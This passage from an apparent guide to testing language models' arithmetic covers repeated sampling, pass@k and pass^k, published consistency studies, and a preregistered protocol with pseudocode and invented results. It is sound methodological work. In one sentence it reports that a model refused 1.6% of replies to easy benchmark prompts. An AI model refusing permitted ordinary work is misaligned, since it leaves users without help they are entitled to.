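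Two replies per problem are enough to see the difference. If p is the chance of a right answer to a given problem, the chance that exactly one of two replies is right is 2p(1 − p). This will happen on none of the problems for Model A, 32% for Model B and 10% for Model C.

For the average, repeats are much less useful. With n random problems and k replies to each, the variance of the average score is

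(between-problem variance + mean of p(1 − p)/k) / n

The between-problem variance measures how much p differs from one problem to another. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the uncertainty from this variance "data noise" and the uncertainty from the model's varying answers "prediction noise". Repeating the same problems reduces only prediction noise, while adding new problems reduces both.

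For Model C, the between-problem variance is 0.11 and the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.05. The table shows the standard error for different ways of allocating 500 replies from the model.

| Problems | Replies to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 14.9 points |
| 50 | 10 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 5 | 3.5 points |
| 250 | 2 | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 1 | 1.8 points |

With 100 problems, even unlimited repeats would only reduce the standard error to 3.3 points. For any model, if N replies are divided among n problems asked k times each, then n = N/k and the variance is (k × between-problem variance + mean of p(1 − p))/N. This grows with k, so new problems reduce the variance more than repeats do, unless every problem is equally hard, as for Model B, in which case both reduce it equally.

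Repeats make more sense when new problems are expensive or when none are left. A program can produce random sums for free, but problems that people have to write and check take time and money. If a test already includes all 8,100 products of two-digit numbers, a claim about those products has no data noise, so only repeats can make the average more precise.

### pass@k and pass^k

When a model attempts each problem k times, **pass@k** is the share of problems it solves at least once, and **pass^k** is the share it solves every time. When k is 1, both equal ordinary accuracy, also called pass@1.

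If a model has an 80% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The table gives both for the three models.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 80% | over 99.9% | 33% |
| C | 80% | 89% | 71% |

Model B looks best by one measure and worst by the other. A high pass@k is useful when there is a way to pick the right answer out of the k attempts, such as by running each version of a program against a set of tests. Someone who asks a model to multiply two numbers usually can't tell which answer is right without working it out another way. Guessing also inflates pass@k. Flipping a coin to answer "Which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11?" gives a pass@4 of 94%.

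Asking several times and taking a majority vote doesn't require anyone to recognise the right answer. If at least three of five replies have to be right, Model B's accuracy rises to 94%. Models A and C stay at 80%, because a vote can't correct an error the model makes every time and doesn't help on problems the model solves half the time.

Testers often collect more than k replies and calculate the measures from all of them. If a model gets a problem right 5 times out of 6, there are 15 possible sets of four replies, and 5 of those sets contain no errors. The estimate of pass^4 for that problem is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average.

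### One hundred replies to each question

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues ran one of the more thorough tests of consistency in *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025). They gave 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They asked each model every question 100 times, with four versions of the prompt, at temperature zero.

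They then counted a question as passed by three standards, which required a correct answer in all 100 replies, in at least 90, or in at least 51. Guessing would be expected to score 25%. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o beat that by 5 percentage points when all 100 replies had to be right, 11 points when 90 did, and 22 points when 51 did. GPT-4o mini beat it by 4.5, 7.6 and 14.1 points. The same replies can therefore support quite different claims, depending on how much inconsistency the tester accepts.

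Meincke and colleagues also conclude that neither model did significantly better than guessing by the strictest standard. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a program that guessed afresh each time would almost never get a question right 100 times in a row and would score about 0%. The 25% baseline applies to a program that guesses once per question and then repeats that guess.

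The standard prompt told the model how to format its answer. Without this instruction, GPT-4o's score fell by about 9 points by the strictest standard but hardly at all by the majority standard, so the instruction mainly made the model more consistent. Free-form replies may be longer, which would give small differences more chances to affect the answer.

Changing "Please answer the following question" to "I order you to answer the following question" made almost no difference to GPT-4o's overall score, but its accuracy moved by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance, even though the researchers picked them out from 198 questions. A tester who tried both wordings on only one question could have concluded that politeness helps a lot or that it hurts a lot, depending on the question.

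### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google released *Humanity's First Exam* on 24 November 2026 to measure how reliably models do things that people find easy. They started from viral examples of models failing, sorted them into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, following odd instructions and doing simple sums, and wrote new "seed" prompts for each skill. A seed had to be simple and familiar, a model's failure on it had to be surprising, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

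The researchers built a family of prompts from each seed by adding variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. The variants also had to make at least one model fail, this time from a panel of seven. Four people tried each seed with pen and paper, and the researchers dropped the family if fewer than three succeeded. After further checks for ambiguity and wrong answers, 136 families of four prompts remained, or 544 prompts covering 20 skills. More than half of the prompts include a picture.

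The researchers tested 18 models without tools or system instructions and collected six replies to each prompt. Their strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct replies. The five leading models got 96% to 98% of individual replies right but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4.

If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 replies in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual scores are much higher, so the errors must be concentrated. To show where, the last two columns of the table give the scores expected under two different assumptions. One is calculated as if all 16 replies were independent. The other is calculated from each model's measured pass^4 on single prompts, assuming only that the four prompts in a family are independent of each other.

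| Model | pass@1 | pass^4, one prompt | Family pass^4 | If replies were independent | If prompts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% | 84% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% | 77% |

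The last column is close to the real scores, so errors cluster mainly on particular prompts, which a model gets wrong repeatedly, and only weakly in particular families. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four prompts. Different models often failed the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. That prompt had 78 wrong replies out of 108, while the other three had 11 in total.

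Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because almost every family has at least one right answer among its 16 replies. This is weak evidence, since a model could fail three of a family's four prompts every time and still count as able to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 on single prompts is 97.9%, almost the same as its pass^4 of 97.5%. It got about 11 prompts wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time, so most of its shortfall comes from prompts it consistently fails. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model failed all six times and half from prompts with mixed results.

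A measure that requires 16 successes also magnifies problems unrelated to ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its replies, which lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points. The marker, another language model, may have wrongly rejected about 0.3% of all replies. If those errors were random, they would lower a perfect model's score by almost 5 points. Marking errors probably recur on the same prompts, which would make the reduction smaller.

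People got only 90.8% of the final "easy" seeds right on a single try, a lower score than the top models got, even though the researchers had already removed the seeds that people found hardest. The researchers didn't ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with family pass^4.

*Humanity's First Exam* has 12 arithmetic prompts from only 3 families, and visual mistakes account for 73% of its wrong answers. A perfect score on three randomly chosen families would be consistent with failing up to 63% of such families. These three were chosen because they are harder for models than ordinary sums, although 16 of the 18 models came out after that choice.

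The wider group of 40 mathematical and rule-following families shows the effect of reasoning effort more clearly. In this group, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on family pass^4 at high effort but only 55.1% at low effort. Across the whole exam, low effort lowered its score by 1.4 points on pass@4 for single prompts and 9.4 points on pass^4, so the extra working mostly made it more consistent on prompts it could already solve some of the time. However, a model can work out the right result step by step and then write down a different one. This happened in 42 of the 132 cases the researchers examined in which a model, usually one of the smallest, slipped while carrying out a simple procedure in text.

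## A fair protocol, worked through

A fair test starts with a written claim and a plan based on that claim, both fixed before the first result comes in. For example, the claim might be that an invented model, Model X, "multiplies two six-digit numbers correctly at least 95% of the time, with written working and without tools".

### Fix the plan first

The plan covers every choice that a tester could otherwise adjust after seeing the results.

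| Part | Choice for Model X |
|---|---|
| Model | One dated version, through the company's developer interface, within one week |
| Problems | 400 random pairs of six-digit numbers from a published seed |
| Conditions | Answer only; written working; written working with a code interpreter available |
| Settings, answer only | Reasoning off, at most 40 tokens of output |
| Settings, other two | High reasoning effort, at most 32,000 tokens of output |
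| Prompt, answer only | "What is 482763 × 151208? Write just the answer." |
| Prompt, other two | "Calculate 482763 × 151208. End with 'Answer:' and the number." |
| Marking | Every digit right; commas or spaces between digit groups allowed |
| Repeats | The first 50 problems, ten more replies each, with written working |
| Decision | Pass at 389 right or more, fail at 371 or fewer, otherwise undecided |

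The tester leaves the temperature at the company's default and gives no system instructions. The tester has already chosen the prompt's wording using practice problems generated from a different seed. For models whose reasoning can't be turned off, the tester has to drop the answer-only condition and report the omission.

The decision applies to the written-working condition because the claim is about that condition. Its two limits come from the 95% Wilson interval. With 400 problems, the whole interval lies above 95% accuracy if at least 389 answers are right, and below 95% accuracy if at most 371 are. A model with a true accuracy of 98% would pass about 89% of the time, but one with 97% would pass only about 46% of the time, so a tester who expects a score near 97% should use more problems. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would pass by luck about 2% of the time.

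Publishing the plan before the test lets readers check that nobody changed it afterwards. *Specification Before Generation* (2026), a study of how five models write code, registered its plan before any run and allowed changes only as dated additions. It made four, all before the models produced anything. It also tested and froze its marking programs in advance. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) keeps its prompts, pass criteria and marking scripts in a public version history with a digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single character. Someone working alone can do much the same by uploading the plan to a public code repository.

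P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. To guard against it, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered the final protocol, and then applied it to the next suitable model to be released, which was Grok 4.20. Nobody could have tuned the protocol to suit a model that wasn't out yet. This method doesn't work for a claim about a model that people already use, but fresh test problems give some of the same protection.

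### The generator and the main loop

The program below draws the problems, sends the requests and sorts the replies.

```
set the random seed to 61205
problems = empty list
while problems has fewer than 400 entries:
    a = random whole number from 100000 to 999999
    b = random whole number from 100000 to 999999
    if neither (a, b) nor (b, a) is in problems:
        add (a, b) to problems

calls = every problem once in each of the 3 conditions
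add the first 50 problems to calls, 10 times each, with written working
shuffle calls

for each call:
    send the request
    after a connection error or timeout, send it again, up to 5 tries
    save the request, the reply and the number of tries
    if the reply names a different model version: stop the test

    if there is no reply:                  result = "no reply"
    else if the stop reason is a refusal:  result = "refused"
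    else if the reply hit the token limit: result = "cut off"
    else if it has no final answer:        result = "unreadable"
    else if the final answer equals a × b: result = "right"
    else:                                  result = "wrong"
```

This makes 1,700 calls, 1,200 for the main test and 500 for the repeats. If something changes on the company's servers halfway through, shuffling the calls spreads the effect about equally across all three conditions. The check on the model version comes from *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, whose program compares the name in every reply with the planned version and stops if they differ.

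In the third condition, the model has access to the interpreter but the prompt doesn't mention it, so the model decides when to use it. The requests in the other two conditions include no tools.

### What to log and how to count failures

For each call, the log should hold:

- the problem, the condition and the number of the repeat
- the full request, including the tool list
- the full reply, including any tool calls and their results
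- the model version named in the reply, and the time
- the stop reason, and the number of reasoning tokens and other output tokens
- the number of tries, the extracted answer and the result

A separate results file with one row per reply makes the statistics easier. Chandrahas's software reads a table with columns for problem, model, score and repeat. A tester can enter each condition as if it were a separate model.

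Refusals, cut-off replies and unreadable answers count as not correct, and the tester doesn't ask again. *Specification Before Generation* has a similar "one-shot rule", under which nobody may regenerate an output for any reason, although it allows retries after provider errors and empty responses. For Model X, an empty reply that reached the token limit counts as cut off, so the tester doesn't retry it.

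Timeouts are harder to classify because the connection may have failed or the model may still have been writing. A long time limit, such as 30 minutes, makes it less likely that the model was still writing. If there is no reply after five tries, the problem counts as not correct and goes in a separate category.

The tester can then check whether these rules affect the verdict. Kelly and colleagues recalculated their scores, counting every refusal, cut-off reply and technical error as correct. In their ranking of 18 models, only three pairs of neighbours swapped places. Wrong answers made up 95% of all failures, so counting the other failures as correct made little difference except for a few models.

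### An invented result

All the results for Model X below are invented.

| Condition | Right | Wrong | Cut off | Refused | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36 | 364 | 0 | 0 | 9.0% | 6.6% to 12.2% |
| Written working | 392 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 98.0% | 96.1% to 99.0% |
| Code interpreter | 397 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 99.3% | 97.8% to 99.7% |

With written working, the model scores 392, above the limit of 389, so it passes. Counting the two cut-off replies and the refusal as right would raise the score to 395 and would not change the verdict. The logs show that these requests declared no tools and that the replies contained no tool calls.

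The interpreter added five right answers. To see whether that could be chance, the tester compares the two conditions problem by problem.

| | Right with interpreter | Wrong with interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Right without | 390 | 2 |
| Wrong without | 7 | 1 |

Only nine problems had different results in the two conditions, so Chandrahas's software uses the exact form of McNemar's test, which gives a p-value of 0.18. We can't conclude from this that the interpreter helped Model X with six-digit products, but the model had only eight failures to fix, so we can't conclude that the interpreter is useless either. The model called the interpreter on 381 problems. Of its three errors in that condition, one came on a problem where it made no call, and the other two came from miscopying the output.

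Writing out the working made a much larger difference. The model solved 357 problems only when it wrote out its working and one problem only when it didn't, a split far too uneven to be due to chance.

The repeats show how consistent the model is. It solved 47 of the 50 problems in all ten replies, and the other three in nine, seven and two. This gives a pass^10 of 94%, with an interval of 84% to 98%. Eight of the 12 failed replies were to the same problem. Asking again would rarely correct that error, but would often correct errors on the other two problems. These 500 replies stay out of the main score because they cover only 50 problems. Liu and colleagues also used 50 problems per condition to study repeated attempts, but with 32 attempts at each, for a total of 512,000 across 320 combinations of model, number base, operation and length.

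The verdict should state what the test showed and no more:

> The 3 November version of Model X, at high reasoning effort and without tools, correctly multiplied 392 of 400 random pairs of six-digit numbers (98.0%, 95% interval 96.1% to 99.0%). This meets the 95% pass mark set before the test.

The claim "Model X can multiply" would be too broad, because the model got only 9% right when it had to answer immediately, and the test included no seven-digit numbers. The result also doesn't cover the company's chat product.

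### An undecided result

Suppose Model X had got 384 answers right instead of 392 with written working. Its accuracy would be 96.0%, above the 95% pass mark, but the interval would run from 93.6% to 97.5%. The true accuracy could be above or below the pass mark, so under the plan the result would be undecided.

The number of further problems needed depends on how far the model's true accuracy is from 95%. If it is 96%, a new test needs about 3,500 problems to give the model an 80% chance of passing. If it is 97%, about 800 are enough. If it is exactly 95%, no number of problems will reliably settle the question, and the tester may reasonably stop testing.

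The new test needs its own seed, and the tester shouldn't pool its results with the original 400. A second test gives the model another chance to pass by luck, so the report has to include both results. The tester also can't lower the pass mark to 93% and use the old data to declare success, because the new mark would be based on that data.

### With only a chat window

Someone without access to a developer interface can still run a useful test of 30 problems in an hour or two:

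1. Write down the claim, the prompt and the number of problems.
2. Draw the numbers in a spreadsheet with `RANDBETWEEN(100000, 999999)`, then paste them as fixed values so that they don't change.
3. Multiply them in the next column. A six-digit product has at most 12 digits, which a spreadsheet can handle exactly.
4. Choose the model and the reasoning setting by hand, and switch off memory, saved instructions, web search and code if the product allows it.
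5. Start a new chat for each problem, paste in the same prompt and mark only the first answer.
6. Save every chat and note the date, the product, the plan and the settings.

This version is better at refuting a claim than at supporting it. A model with 95% accuracy would get 25 or fewer of the 30 problems right less than 2% of the time, so a score that low is good evidence against the 95% claim. A perfect score is much weaker evidence for it, because a model with 93% accuracy would get all 30 right about 11% of the time. Under the Wilson rule, a perfect score would support the claim only if the test had at least 73 problems.

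A chat window may hide tool calls and the exact model version, so however many problems the tester tries, the result applies only to the product on that day and not to the model's own arithmetic. Thirty problems are too few to rank two good models or to show which lengths give a model trouble. The tester also can't measure consistency from one reply per problem.

### A reporting checklist

A reader should be able to find each of these in the report of an arithmetic test:

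1. **Claim:** the operation, lengths, conditions and pass mark, with the date on which the tester fixed them
2. **Model:** the exact version, the provider and the test dates
3. **Settings:** reasoning effort, temperature, output limit and system instructions
4. **Problems:** the generator and seed, or the full list, and how the tester chose them
5. **Prompt:** the exact text, and the alternatives tried on practice problems
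6. **Tools:** which were available, and how often the model called them
7. **Marking:** the rule, how the tester checked the answer key, and the counts of refusals, cut-off replies and other non-answers
8. **Number of problems:** the total in each condition, and why it is enough for the claim
9. **Uncertainty:** an interval for each score, and paired results for each comparison
10. **Repeats:** how many replies per problem, and how many problems the model solved every time
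11. **Data:** every reply, or at least the result for every problem

Much of this agrees with published advice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, which is how well each benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Its 29 expert reviewers found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 17.1% drew any of their questions at random. These figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

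Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations are to define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the test's validity. Generating problems at random satisfies several of these. In their example of what can go wrong otherwise, the problems come from a school competition that bans calculators. They use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

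A test can also be designed to exclude arithmetic. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is meant to measure reasoning, so its creators gave their own model a calculator to keep arithmetic mistakes from affecting the score. Bean and colleagues would prefer to build this into the benchmark by having each model write an expression for the marking program to evaluate, so that every model gets the same help.

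Two of the recommendations add to the checklist above. The first is error analysis, which for Model X would mean reading the five wrong answers to see whether the model multiplied badly or miscopied a digit. The second is to explain why the task matters. Few people need a model to multiply six-digit numbers without a calculator, so a tester should say whether the aim is to predict errors in real work or to learn how the model calculates. However, none of the 27 items in the checklists by Bean and colleagues covers the exact model version, the reasoning effort or a decision rule. Their advice is for people who build benchmarks, while these details belong to a particular run.

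*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge, and NIST asked for comments on a draft by 31 March 2026. A second NIST document recommends mixed models, which are statistical models that can give each question its own difficulty, and applies them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. A Wilson interval is enough for 400 random products with one reply each, but a mixed model could make better use of a test with several language models and many repeats. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. In an arithmetic test, many of the mistakes happen in those two steps, when choosing the problems and reaching a verdict.

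The table rates four tests against the checklist as evidence for a claim about arithmetic. "No" means that the published account doesn't include the item or falls well short of it. This isn't always a fault, because the tests had different aims. Bolton and colleagues, for example, wanted to know what kinds of errors models make, which doesn't require a pass mark. None of the four tests has a pass mark, so none can directly confirm or refute a claim like the one about Model X. The two large random tests also lack repeats, and the two tests with repeats have very few arithmetic problems.

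| Item | sanand0 | Bie and colleagues | Bolton and colleagues | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | No: informal check | Partly: no pass mark | Partly: no pass mark | Partly: no pass mark |
| Model | Partly: some dated names | Partly: product names | Yes: named open models | Partly: product names |
| Settings | No | No | Yes: greedy, ten tokens | Partly: effort, then defaults |
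| Problems | Partly: listed, hand-picked | Yes: random by length | Yes: complete or random | Partly: chosen for failures |
| Prompt | No | Yes: exact text | Yes: bare sum | Partly: a fifth public |
| Tools | No | Partly: one run with code | Yes: no room for calls | Yes: off |
| Marking | Partly: key corrected later | Yes: lenient, with examples | Yes: every digit | Yes: AI marker, audited |
| Number of problems | No: 7 | Yes: 100 per length | Yes: 16,991 | No: 12 on arithmetic |
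| Uncertainty | No | Partly: some charts | Partly: parity only | Yes: clustered intervals |
| Repeats | Yes: five | No | No | Yes: six |
| Data | Partly: some transcripts | No | Partly: code | Partly: public prompts |
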